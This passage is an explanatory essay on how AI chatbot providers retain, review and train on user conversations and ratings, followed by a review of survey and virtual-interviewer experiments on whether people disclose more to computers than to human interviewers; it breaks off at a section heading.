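# Disclosure to machines and to humans, and what it means for AI feedback data

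## How assistants collect user data, and why candor matters

An AI assistant is a program that answers messages written in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask them for help with spreadsheets and recipes, and also with illness, debt and failing marriages. The companies keep many of these conversations, search them for signs of harm and train later models on some of them. How well the searches and the training work depends on what people are willing to tell the assistant.

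Researchers studied people's willingness to disclose long before chatbots existed, often by asking the same awkward questions through a computer and through a human interviewer. People often admit more to the computer. They may also hold back if they expect a human to read their answer or someone to keep and reuse it. Disclosure here means telling another party something personal or sensitive about oneself. Candor means saying what one believes or did, without omitting or altering it to suit the listener.

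### From a message to training data

Maya, an invented user, tells ChatGPT that she has drunk a bottle of wine most nights since the spring, that her husband does not know how much she drinks, and that she would like to cut down. The reply suggests a gradual plan and warns that a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can become seriously ill. Maya clicks the thumbs-up button.

OpenAI now has a conversation log, the stored record of what a user and an assistant wrote to each other. The log stays in Maya's account until she deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it then disappears from her screen immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless the company has already separated it from her account or must keep it for security or legal reasons.

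A person may read the log. OpenAI says its staff or contractors may open a user's chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It also sends selected portions to contractors for annotation, which means labeling examples so that a model can learn from them. Companies tend to say that people review only a limited subset of chats, but Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that they rarely specify what puts a chat in that subset. Maya will probably never learn whether anyone read hers. Providers also run software that looks for signs of danger, and they may refer an alarming conversation to the police.

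If Maya hasn't changed the default setting, OpenAI may also use the exchange to train its models. In the simplest case, the text serves as an example for a model to imitate, but her thumbs-up makes another use possible.

### Ratings and reward models

A click like Maya's is preference data, a record of which response a person chose or how they rated it. In the textbook procedure, a person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The company collects many such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model assigns each reply a score, and the difference between two replies' scores gives the predicted chance that a person would pick one over the other. The company then has the assistant write replies to many messages, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This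 stage uses the reward model's scores in place of human choices, so any errors in the original choices carry over into the assistant's training.

Companies commonly pay for these comparisons. A paid annotator follows written guidelines, rates messages the company has selected, and has no personal stake in the answer. The annotator can judge whether a reply to Maya is accurate and kind, but not whether it would help her. Maya knows her own situation, and in a month she will know whether the plan worked. But she rates a single reply seconds after reading it, without guidelines, and only because she feels like it. Her thumbs-up might mean that the advice was good or, equally, that she was relieved nobody scolded her.

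Some paid reviewers work from real users' conversations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better replies, which Google uses to improve later responses.

King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six US developers and coded user feedback and human-annotated conversations as separate sources of training data. They found both in Google's policies, only annotated conversations in OpenAI's, and only feedback in Anthropic's. They found nothing definite on either for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI now says explicitly, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that it may train on the whole of a conversation that a user has rated, but it does not explain how. The rating could be used to train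 a reward model, to select a good conversation for the model to imitate, or for neither.

### What the consumer terms allow

King and colleagues read 28 documents, most of them in their May 2025 versions, and concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thin. Its written policies did not address the question, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and they marked the company "Not Specified" in their own table. Meta offered no clear way to opt out, while Microsoft offered one and promised to remove names, addresses and other identifying details before training.

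Christakis compared five services in February 2026, looking at help pages and settings screens as well as policies. Training was on by default for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok. The Chinese service DeepSeek reserved the right to train on chats and mentioned an opt-out without clearly describing where to find it. Services usually don't train on business customers' chats unless those customers opt in.

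The current pages of the three best-known providers, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, bear most of this out.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Yes, if the user's setting allows it |
| Way to keep one chat out | Temporary Chat | Temporary chat | Incognito chat |
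| Storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat; up to 5 years, de-identified, for training |
| Human review | For abuse, support, legal matters and, without an opt-out, model improvement | For quality and safety; reviewed chats stay up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | For safety and misuse, and for improvement depending on settings, as Christakis reports |
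| Effect of a rating | The whole conversation may enter training, even after an opt-out | With "Keep activity" off, Google still collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Anthropic keeps the associated data for 5 years |

King and colleagues and Christakis both say that Anthropic trains Claude on users' chats by default, while Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says it uses chats "if you choose to allow us to". Anthropic (2025) told existing users that after October 8, 2025 they would have to select a setting to go on using Claude. Christakis's account explains how both descriptions can be true. The setting appeared on a screen that users had to accept, and those who accepted without changing it had agreed to training. Both studies also say that Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if a user opts out. Anthropic's current page ties the 30 days to deletion, so users who never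 delete a chat should not assume that it will be gone in a month.

Companies may still review or keep some chats after a user opts out. Google's reviewers may read chats for safety purposes even when "Keep activity" is off. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the scores those systems assign for up to seven.

Companies can also obtain conversations for training through ratings. Christakis counted two services, ChatGPT and Grok, where clicking a thumb icon overrides the user's opt-out for that conversation. Google's current terms have much the same effect, because Google collects recent chats along with feedback and may use them to develop its models. If Maya had switched off training before she wrote, her account of her drinking would have stayed out of OpenAI's training data until she signaled that the reply had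 helped. Users who understand this have a good reason never to rate the conversations that matter most to them.

### When courts can obtain logs

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when providers may hand over the contents of communications they store. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that prompts and replies both count as contents. Colorado Lawyer concludes that the Act therefore probably prevents a civil litigant from subpoenaing a subscriber's chats from a company like OpenAI. Police can still obtain a warrant, and a litigant can still demand the chats from the opponent who wrote them. Christakis (2026), in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, gives divorce and employment disputes as examples. TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found only 12 public court cases in two years that cited chatbot conversations.

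Chat logs can also become evidence when the provider itself is sued. The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its logs preserved. On May 13, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid tiers but not its Enterprise or Edu customers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the obligation ended on September 26, 2025, but the company still held some data from April to September of that year, which only a small legal and security team could access. In December, Christakis reports, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give opposing counsel 20 million conversations.

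Had Maya written in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next morning, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy.

### Who is listening now, and what happens later

People can easily confuse who seems to be listening as Maya types with what may happen to her words afterwards. Only a program seems to be listening. It can't look dismayed when she mentions the bottle, and it doesn't know her husband. But contractors may later review her words, a company may train on them or use them for advertising, and a court may call for them. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, with personalization on by default, and Christakis found that this personalization draws on past chats when the user has memory switched on. OpenAI says that it does not share conversations with advertisers, and Google says that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

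Who is present when someone discloses information can vary independently of how that information is used later. Someone who fills in a questionnaire alone at a computer faces no interviewer but knows that researchers will read the answers. A patient in a consulting room speaks to another person, but that person is bound by professional secrecy. An experiment that replaces a human interviewer with a computer therefore changes the audience but may not change what happens to the answers afterward. If people admit more to the computer, that doesn't show they have stopped caring about how their answers will be used.

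Christakis argues that uncertainty about what is recorded leads some people to say too much, because the interface feels private, and others to say too little, once they begin to doubt that it is. This is plausible, but the evidence on what users believe is too weak to establish it. Christakis concedes that no large, nationally representative study has measured what ordinary users think happens to a message after they send it.

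### Three ways the data can go wrong

Selection bias arises when some people or conversations never enter the data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein, who left the preservation order in the OpenAI litigation standing, called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. If the judge was right, the logs that remain after ordinary deletion make infringement look rarer than it is.

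Withholding means leaving out part of what one would otherwise have said in a recorded conversation. Maya might describe the wine but not mention that she sometimes drives to work the next morning still feeling its effects. OpenAI would then have a record of the conversation that omits the driving.

Misreporting means giving an answer or rating that differs from one's true state or preference. For example, Maya might write "two glasses" when she drank a bottle.

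A company can count the users who have switched off training, but it can't tell when someone has left out a fact. Maya's "two glasses" looks exactly like the same words from a person who drank two glasses. Collecting more logs does not help if the new ones have the same gaps. The omission can also distort the feedback. Told about two glasses, the assistant may reassure Maya, and she may sincerely give the answer a thumbs-up. Training on that rating would reinforce a reassuring answer, even though it is the wrong one for someone who drinks a bottle a night.

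### Why more disclosure is not more truth

Getting people to disclose more does not always make their answers more accurate. Survey researchers who lack an independent record sometimes assume that the method that draws out more admissions gets more honest answers. This is reasonable for heavy drinking among adults, because most people who misreport it understate it. But if a new questionnaire produces more reports of something people like to boast about, such as voting or regular exercise, the extra reports may be false. Only evidence from outside the conversation, such as a blood test or an electoral roll, can show which answers are accurate.

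Chat logs make the inference even less reliable. A novelist may write to an assistant in the voice of an alcoholic, and a worried friend may find it simpler to say "I" than to explain whose drinking it is. Both messages would be counted as sensitive disclosures, even though neither writer has reported a drinking problem of their own.

Candor often involves no disclosure. A thumbs-down on a bad recipe reveals almost nothing about the person who clicked it, but it is useful for training only if it is sincere. A company needs users to disclose personal information if it wants to notice when they are in danger, but for good preference data it mostly needs honest ratings. An assistant that gets users to disclose more may not make their ratings more honest.

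## Survey experiments comparing computers with human interviewers

People conceal a lot from interviewers. Turner, Ku and colleagues cite an estimate that American women interviewed face to face reported only about 35 percent of their abortions. To get fuller answers, researchers tried having a computer ask the questions instead.

To find out whether this works, researchers run mode experiments. A mode effect is a difference in answers that comes from how the question is asked, for example in person or by computer. Researchers randomly assign each respondent to answer the same questions with an interviewer, on a paper form or on a computer. Each group should then have about the same share of heavy drinkers. If 12 percent admit to heavy drinking in one group and 17 percent in another, the gap comes either from the mode or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely chance alone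 is to produce a gap that large. Letting respondents choose the mode would ruin the comparison, because those with the most to hide might all pick the computer. Some researchers question the same people twice, once by each method, though the first interview may influence the second.

### Computer interviews about suicide

Some of the earliest comparisons come from psychiatry. At the University of Wisconsin, the psychiatrist John Greist and David Gustafson, a professor of preventive medicine, programmed a computer to ask patients about suicidal thoughts and estimate the risk of an attempt. In a 1973 study by Greist and colleagues, 22 patients took the interview and preferred it to talking to a physician. Time's *A computer may know* reported that the program interviewed hundreds of depressed patients, and that in 72 cases the team compared its predictions with those of therapists who had met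 the patients face to face. In a pilot test published in 1974, the computer was better than experienced clinicians at predicting who would attempt suicide and slightly worse at predicting who would not.

These results are weak evidence about candor. The program also combined the answers into a prediction, while the clinicians used their judgment, so its predictions could have been more accurate even if patients had told both the same things. The numbers were also small, since the computer's success in the 72 cases included correctly identifying just three patients.

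A later hospital study, *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, has a similar problem. Levine, Ancil and Roberts had 102 patients who had deliberately harmed themselves answer a computer first and then a psychiatrist. The computer predicted suicidality better. But Levine and colleagues also found that a patient's personality affected how the psychiatrist perceived the symptoms, so the psychiatrist may have heard the same facts and weighed them differently.

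### Turner's experiment with teenage boys

By the 1990s, survey researchers had a more private method, audio computer-assisted self-interviewing. The respondent hears a recorded voice read each question through headphones and presses a numbered key to answer. Nobody else in the room hears the questions, and people who read poorly can still take part.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males and published the results in 1998. They randomly assigned 1,690 respondents, aged 15 to 19, to the audio computer or a self-administered paper questionnaire. Reported rates of sex with another male, injection drug use and sex with someone who injected drugs were at least three times as high on the computer as on paper. An opinion column, IGF Culture Watch's *Kinsey, Computers and Kids* (1999), reported that 1.5 percent of the paper group disclosed sex with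 another male. A magazine account, POZ's *Say What*, reported that the computer group's rate was almost four times as high.

The experiment compared boys who answered by computer with boys who wrote on a paper form, so it did not test POZ's conclusion that boys find it easier to confess to a computer than to a person. Reading ability might explain part of the gap. Turner and colleagues themselves warned that paper forms may be difficult for less literate youths, according to Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998). A boy who gets lost in a long questionnaire may leave out an answer he would have given to a recorded voice.

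Education Week also quoted a prevention expert who worried that national drug policy rested on underestimates. She qualified this with "if this is correct," since some of the extra reports might have been false.

### When more admissions are more accurate

Suppose a share *p* of respondents have done something embarrassing. Of those who have, a share *u* deny it. Of those who haven't, a share *f* wrongly say that they have, through carelessness, confusion or bravado. The share who report the behavior is then

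*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

In a hypothetical survey of graduates, 20 percent have failed a course. With an interviewer, 40 percent of those who failed deny it, and 1 percent of the others wrongly claim a failure, so the survey records a failure rate of 12.8 percent. A computer version records 16.8 percent. Perhaps only 20 percent of those who failed now deny it, which would reduce the share of wrong answers from 8.8 to 4.8 percent. But the recorded rate would also be 16.8 percent if denials stayed the same and false claims rose from 1 to 6 percent, and then 12.8 percent of all answers would be wrong. The recorded rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the computer version made answers more or less accurate.

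Estimates of rare behaviors are especially vulnerable to false reports, because nearly all respondents haven't engaged in the behavior and could falsely say they have. If 1.5 percent of boys in Turner's survey really had had sex with another male, false reports from 4 percent of the rest would have raised the reported rate to 5.4 percent, which accounts for most of the increase that POZ described. Comparing the rates alone can't rule this out.

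Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent graduates of a university to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire, and compared their answers with the university's records. The records showed who had something to admit, so the researchers could count false denials directly. According to the summary in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, a meta-analysis by Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), graduates concealed significantly less about undesirable matters, such as bad grades, on the web than from a telephone interviewer. The extra admissions on the web therefore matched the graduates' records.

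Gnambs and Kaspar describe two further checks in which computers also drew more accurate answers. In one, answers about risky sex predicted sexually transmitted infections better when given in an audio computer survey than when given to an interviewer. In the other, reports of drug use matched biological tests better when made on a computer than on paper. Gnambs and Kaspar also cite an experiment by Lelkes and colleagues in which anonymity produced more admissions but less accurate ones, perhaps because people who cannot be held to account take less care. A higher rate of admission is more accurate when most errors in a survey are denials and the new method adds few false claims. That seems to have been true of the graduates, who answered simple questions about their own grades.

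*Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* compared the answers that 139 women and 259 men, many of them sex workers, gave to an audio computer and to an interviewer at a clinic near Mombasa, Kenya. Some differences looked like greater candor with the computer. When asked by computer, 10.8 percent of the men reported injecting drugs, compared with 2.3 percent in the interview. But 49.3 percent of the women told the computer that they had paid for sex, compared with 5.8 percent in the interview, and the authors called the higher figure surprising. Many women may have thought the question was whether someone had paid them, a confusion an interviewer could have cleared up.

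The Kenyan participants also reported sex work, anal sex and sex between men *less* often to the computer. The researchers had recruited people for an HIV trial on the basis of these behaviors, so some volunteers may have had a reason to claim them in front of an interviewer. When people think a listener wants to hear about behavior they would usually hide, removing the listener can lower the reported rate. Most participants thought their computer answers were more honest, but an honest answer can still be wrong if the person misunderstood the question.

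### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 experiments published from 1969 to 1994. They expressed each result as the difference in average disclosure between two groups, divided by the spread of individual scores. On this scale, computers raised disclosure by 0.62 compared with face-to-face interviews and by 0.20 compared with paper. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person at the computer disclosed more than about 73 percent of those facing an interviewer and 58 percent of those writing on paper.

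The average effect over all 39 studies was 0.33. This is a poor guide to any particular survey, because it mixes two very different comparisons and because six outliers pulled it up. When Weisband and Kiesler removed them, the average fell to 0.21. The effect was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for other questions (0.16).

Gnambs and Kaspar compared only paper and computer forms that respondents filled in themselves, without an interviewer. They counted admissions of particular behaviors, not attitudes or personality: drug and alcohol use, sexual practices, delinquency, and having been a victim of abuse or having planned or attempted suicide. Across 460 comparisons with about 125,000 people, the rate of admission on a computer was 1.19 times the rate on paper. They call this figure an odds ratio, but they calculated it by dividing one percentage by the other. If 10 percent admit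 something on paper, about 12 percent would admit it on a computer.

This modest gain varied by topic. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behavior and 1.17 for substance use. The ratios for delinquency and victimization were smaller and could be due to chance. Turner's threefold differences were therefore far from typical, even among comparisons of the same kind.

Other meta-analyses found little or no difference between computers and paper. According to Gnambs and Kaspar, Richman and colleagues (1999) found only small and generally insignificant advantages for computers. *Meta-analysis in a digitalized world* reports that Dodou and de Winter (2014) found no difference, but criticizes their evidence because some of it came from computers without an internet connection, where people take tests in different conditions. Gnambs and Kaspar's later paper, *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based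 Questionnaires*, compared computer and paper scores on scales of social desirability, personality and psychopathology, and found an overall effect of 0.01.

The same two researchers found a gain in one meta-analysis and none in the other, probably because the two analyses measured different things. Someone asked about cocaine use knows the answer and may want to hide it. A social desirability scale is meant to measure a general tendency to give answers that make one look good, often by asking people whether they are free of faults that nearly everyone has. Some people who score high on such a scale are deliberately trying to look good, while others sincerely believe their answers. A review of survey methods, *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, reports that deliberate impression management changes with whether answers are public or anonymous, while self-deception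 does not. Someone who sincerely believes that he never loses his temper will therefore give the same answer on paper and on a screen.

Joinson's *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires* (1999), a randomized experiment, found lower social desirability scores on the web than on paper, and lower scores when people were anonymous. The later averages suggest that the difference between web and paper does not hold in general. But there is fairly good evidence that computers have a small advantage over paper when the questions are about facts that people know and want to hide.

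### Interviewers, bystanders and computers

A common explanation is that people tell computers more because no interviewer is there to judge them. If so, a paper form should bring most of the same benefit, and it does. Weisband and Kiesler found that computers increased disclosure about three times as much when compared with interviewers as when compared with paper forms. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), cited by Gnambs and Kaspar, reviewed seven studies of illicit drug use and found that people reported it at a median of 1.3 times the rate when they filled in the questions themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Moving from paper to computer multiplied reports of sensitive matters by only 1.08.

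A weakness of this evidence is that only six of Weisband and Kiesler's 39 studies compared a computer with both an interviewer and a paper form. Most of the contrast therefore comes from comparing two groups of experiments, which may have differed in their questions or respondents. Still, the size of the gap and the agreement between reviews strongly suggest that the interviewer matters most.

Part of the reason computers do better than paper seems to be that other people can see a sheet of paper. The absence of an interviewer can't explain the difference, since neither method uses one. Gnambs and Kaspar describe experiments in which a parent's presence led adolescents to underreport drinking and marijuana use on paper forms but not on computers. In their own analysis of American samples, the advantage of computers was much larger when people answered alone (a predicted ratio of 1.61) than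 in groups (1.18). A survey administrator's presence made no significant difference.

Answering on a computer can also be less private than answering on paper. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, Beebe, Harrison and colleagues (1998) asked 368 adolescents at a school in St. Paul, Minnesota, about drugs, sex, crime and abuse. Students who answered on paper reported more of most behaviors than those who used computers. Among the computer users, those who sat very close to others reported the least. A neighbor can easily read a screen in a crowded computer room, while a student can shield a sheet of paper with an arm.

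A US telephone experiment in 1999 and 2000 compared a human interviewer with a recorded voice. Adults randomly assigned to the recording had 1.6 to 1.8 times the odds of reporting sexual experience with someone of the same gender as those assigned to the interviewer. The difference was larger in homes with children. A child may overhear what a parent tells an interviewer, whereas respondents answered the recording by pressing keys. The experiment therefore changed both who asked the questions and who could overhear the answers.

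People may also trust computers in a special way, imagining that their answers disappear once entered or becoming so absorbed in the task that they forget who will read the results. Weisband and Kiesler reasoned that if people were careless with computers because they didn't understand them, the effect should shrink as computers became familiar. It did shrink, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to much less in the early 1990s. But the effect was no smaller among students, who should have known computers better than other adults did. Gnambs and Kaspar found that the advantage over paper fell from a predicted 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 by 2005. They suggest that the novelty of computers wore off and the web then created a new kind of survey. That may be right, but several other explanations could fit the same pattern.

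Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished study in which a small on-screen image of the interviewer did not inhibit people the way the interviewer's presence did. Experiments with animated and AI interviewers have since tested the effect of on-screen interviewers more fully. The survey evidence suggests that much of the computer's advantage in eliciting disclosure comes from keeping answers from people who are present, and that any special trust in the machine adds little.

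### From fixed questions to conversation

Most of the computers in these experiments read out questions and stored the answers. They didn't express sympathy, ask what had happened next or tell anyone to see a doctor. An AI assistant does all of these things, and its replies can change what a person says later. A kind reply may draw out a secret the person didn't intend to tell, and a lecture may end the conversation. An experiment with a fixed questionnaire can't measure either effect.

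Letting people answer in their own words may change the result, even when the computer doesn't reply. *The Effect of Survey Mode on Socially Undesirable Responses to Open-Ended Questions* (2014) found *fewer* socially undesirable answers online under one statistical model and no significant effect of survey mode under another. It concluded that online surveys may not affect the content of open-ended answers. This is a single working paper, but it is a reason not to assume a gain in disclosure on yes-or-no questions carries over to free text.

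Conversation through a screen does not reliably increase disclosure either. *Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis of people communicating with each other through computers, found more self-disclosure face to face, though the difference depended on how researchers measured disclosure and designed their studies. Someone typing to a friend still has a human listener but can't hear the friend's voice or see their expression. An assistant replies without a human listener, and neither a questionnaire nor a chat with a friend can test that combination.

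Gnambs and Kaspar included only anonymous surveys, because earlier research had indicated that computers had an advantage only in such surveys. Most ChatGPT users write from an account, so if the advantage does depend on anonymity, the 1.19 ratio may not apply to them. Promises of confidentiality and warnings about reuse could also change answers, which later experiments test directly.

Finally, survey researchers ask everyone the same questions, so they can count the ones people skip. In *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics*, a randomized trial in rural South Africa, people who entered their own answers on an electronic device reported the most stigmatized sexual behaviors about 2 percentage points more often, a relative increase of 45 percent. They also skipped more questions, by a similar amount. Maya's log has no skipped question to count because nobody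 asked her whether she drove to work the morning after drinking.

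## Experiments with virtual and AI interviewers

Some researchers have built machines that behave more like human interviewers than the computers in the survey experiments did. The older ones are virtual humans, animated characters that speak, nod and ask follow-up questions. The newer ones run on language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Researchers can remove the interviewer's face, or change what people believe about who controls it, while keeping the questions the same. This lets them find out which part of a human interviewer makes people hold back.

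### What people believed at USC

For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health interview with a virtual human. The character began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with a cheerful question, such as what the person was most proud of. It nodded as people spoke and said it was sorry to hear bad news.

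The experimenters told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character, and told others that it was a puppet whose lines were chosen by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. Independently of this story, they varied whether a program or a hidden operator really ran the character, so some participants in each group were wrong about what they were talking to. All participants were alone in the room.

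In questionnaires after the interview, participants who thought a program ran the character scored 16.54 on fear of negative evaluation, against 18.61 for those who thought a human operator did. On impression management, the deliberate effort to look good, the scores were 56.29 and 59.76. Whether a program or an operator actually ran the character made no significant difference to either score. The program made more mistakes than the operators did, and participants found it harder to use, but this didn't make them more guarded.

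Gratch and colleagues report an effect size of 0.75 for the difference in fear, on the same scale that Weisband and Kiesler used, but their own statistics imply about 0.39. With two groups of similar size, the effect size is roughly 2√(*F*/*df*), where *F* is the test statistic and *df* is a little less than the number of people. They report an *F* of 4.90 with 130 degrees of freedom, which gives 0.39, and their means and standard errors give almost the same answer. An effect of this size means that the average person in the computer group was less afraid than about 65 percent of the operator group, rather than the 77 percent that 0.75 would imply. Their effect size for impression management, 0.37, is about right. Belief in a hidden observer had a modest effect on both scores, and with *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.05, even that is uncertain.

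The exclusions are a more serious problem. The team dropped 21 sessions because the operator had found out what the participant believed, and nine more because the software broke down. It also dropped everyone who later gave the wrong answer when asked what had controlled the character. That left 154 people, so by subtraction about 64, more than a quarter of the sample, had failed this check.

Random assignment makes two groups comparable only as long as they stay intact. Suppose anxious people more readily believe that someone is watching them. Among participants told about the operator, anxious people would tend to pass the check and relaxed people would tend to fail it. Among those told about the program, anxious people would be more likely to suspect a hidden observer and drop out of the sample. The remaining operator group would then report more fear even if the story had affected nobody.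 Comparing everyone as originally assigned would avoid this problem, but Gratch and colleagues give results only for the reduced sample.

They acknowledge that neither questionnaire measured how much anyone disclosed. A second article on the experiment, in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, partly addressed this. According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an outside observer rated how willing people were to disclose when they answered sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their families. People who thought they were speaking only to a computer were rated more willing, and their faces showed more intense sadness. These measures strengthen the result because they don't rely on people's later reports about themselves. But they come from the same experiment, so the same doubts about who remained in it apply, and nobody checked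 whether the franker-sounding answers were true.

In the operator story, a stranger was watching the participant's face live. One participant said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." In the computer story, no one was watching live, but the researchers filmed both groups and analyzed the recordings later. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a live listener. Maya, typing to ChatGPT about her drinking, is in the position of the computer group, but the experiment doesn't test the effect of someone reading later, such as the contractor who might open her log next week.

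A single session also cannot show whether the relief lasts. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients gave more socially desirable answers to a virtual human over time, while patients who used a text-based system gave fewer.

### When the chat partner is only called human

Two experiments with typed or scripted chat did not find that people disclosed less to a chat partner they believed was a person. They should have disclosed less if the thought of a human listener makes people hold back.

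In the first, by Ho, Hancock and Miner, people discussed either a worry or their schedule for the day. The researchers told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a person wrote every reply because the chatbots of the time couldn't respond well enough to someone in distress. In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho reports that people disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot as to the supposed person, and felt just as much better for it. In a doctoral dissertation, however, Ho (2018) reports that disclosure behavior did depend on the partner's supposed identity.

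*Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on companion chatbots, reports that the experiment had only 98 participants. An experiment of that size would miss an effect as large as USC's about half the time. We can reasonably conclude that the label made no large difference, but it may have made a smaller one.

The second experiment found the opposite of the USC result. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, even though most of them suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction itself had an effect, whether or not people believed it.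 The result is only suggestive, because the sample was small and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

The two teams may have measured different things. Warren-Smith and colleagues counted words, on subjects such as work, social life and personal goals, where most people have little to hide. People may write more to Sam out of courtesy, or because a person seems more likely to care. In an interview about symptoms, they also risk feeling ashamed in front of a human listener. The same user could show both patterns. For example, Maya might tell a human friend far more about her week than she tells ChatGPT, but not mention the wine to her friend.

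### Faces and voices

In *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, Lind and colleagues (2013) tried to find out what makes audio computer interviews effective. They compared the answers of 235 people across four kinds of interview: a human interviewer face to face, a voice alone, and two animated interviewers, one with more facial movement than the other. All four used the same person's voice, and the animations copied that person's facial movements. Face-to-face and voice-only answers differed on ten questions, and people generally disclosed more to the voice alone. The voice was the same in both, so it can't explain the difference.

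In *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, Pickard and Roster (2020) randomly assigned 158 students to be interviewed by a recorded voice, an animated interviewer or a human, and asked them sensitive, open-ended questions. Trained judges scored the answers for disclosure, and the students also rated their own. Disclosure was higher with the voice alone than in the other two groups combined, and did not differ significantly between the animated and human interviewers. Pickard and Roster conclude that the mere presence of a face can inhibit people.

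This is plausible, but combining the two groups weakens the argument. Half of the combined group faced a real person, so the group would have disclosed less than the voice-only group even if only real people inhibited disclosure. The claim that seeing a face inhibits disclosure therefore depends on the animated interviewer having elicited about as little as the human did. With some fifty students in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference between those two.

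An older theory explains how both the USC result and this one could be right. According to the psychologist Jim Blascovich, people react socially to an on-screen character if they believe it represents a human or if it behaves like one. *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* (Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima, 2018) cites an experiment in which people kept more distance from characters that appeared to look at them, even though they knew the characters were computer programs. On this theory, an animated face may make Maya more guarded even if she is certain nobody is behind it.

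But a face does not always have this effect. Kang and Morie (2013) asked 294 people recruited online about breaches of social norms such as lying. Some read the questions as plain text, and others got them from an animated character without facial expressions. For half of each group, the interviewer first admitted to the same misbehavior. Kang and Morie had expected the character to make people present themselves more favorably, but neither the face nor the admissions made a significant difference overall. In the group whose character confessed, people who worry about their public image gave less flattering answers about themselves than people who don't. Kang and Morie highlight this result, but none of the other three groups showed such a difference, so it may well be chance.

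The survey was anonymous and participants never met a researcher, so they may have had little reason to hold back in any condition. A blank face may also be too unlike a person to affect how much people disclose. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, describes a counseling experiment in which users did disclose less when the chatbot had a visual appearance, especially if its personality was introverted.

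Self-disclosure by the machine has no consistent effect either. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports that one chatbot that talked about itself led users to share deeper thoughts over time, while another that responded to users' disclosures with deep disclosures of its own failed to create intimacy.

Human-likeness also includes the ability to hold a conversation. One experiment compared several conversational agents with a face-to-face interview and an online survey. The agents that were better at conversation drew more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions, and whether an agent had a body mattered less. If this carries over to language models, which converse far better than those agents did, people may lose some of the privacy they feel with a machine as it gets better at talking.

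Yokotani and colleagues had 55 Japanese university students talk to both a virtual interviewer and a male clinical psychologist with more than ten years' experience, in random order. Students felt more rapport with the psychologist and told him about more symptoms overall, but they told the virtual interviewer about more sex-related symptoms. The higher overall count is weak evidence about candor, because the psychologist used a different and longer interview and asked about symptoms over the student's whole life as well as current ones. The result for sex-related symptoms is more interesting, since students mentioned more of them in the shorter interview. But the researchers searched for whichever symptoms favored the machine, and a search through many symptoms is likely to find some difference by chance. The result does agree with the survey experiments, where sexual behavior was among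 the topics on which computers helped most.

### Service members and the anonymous form

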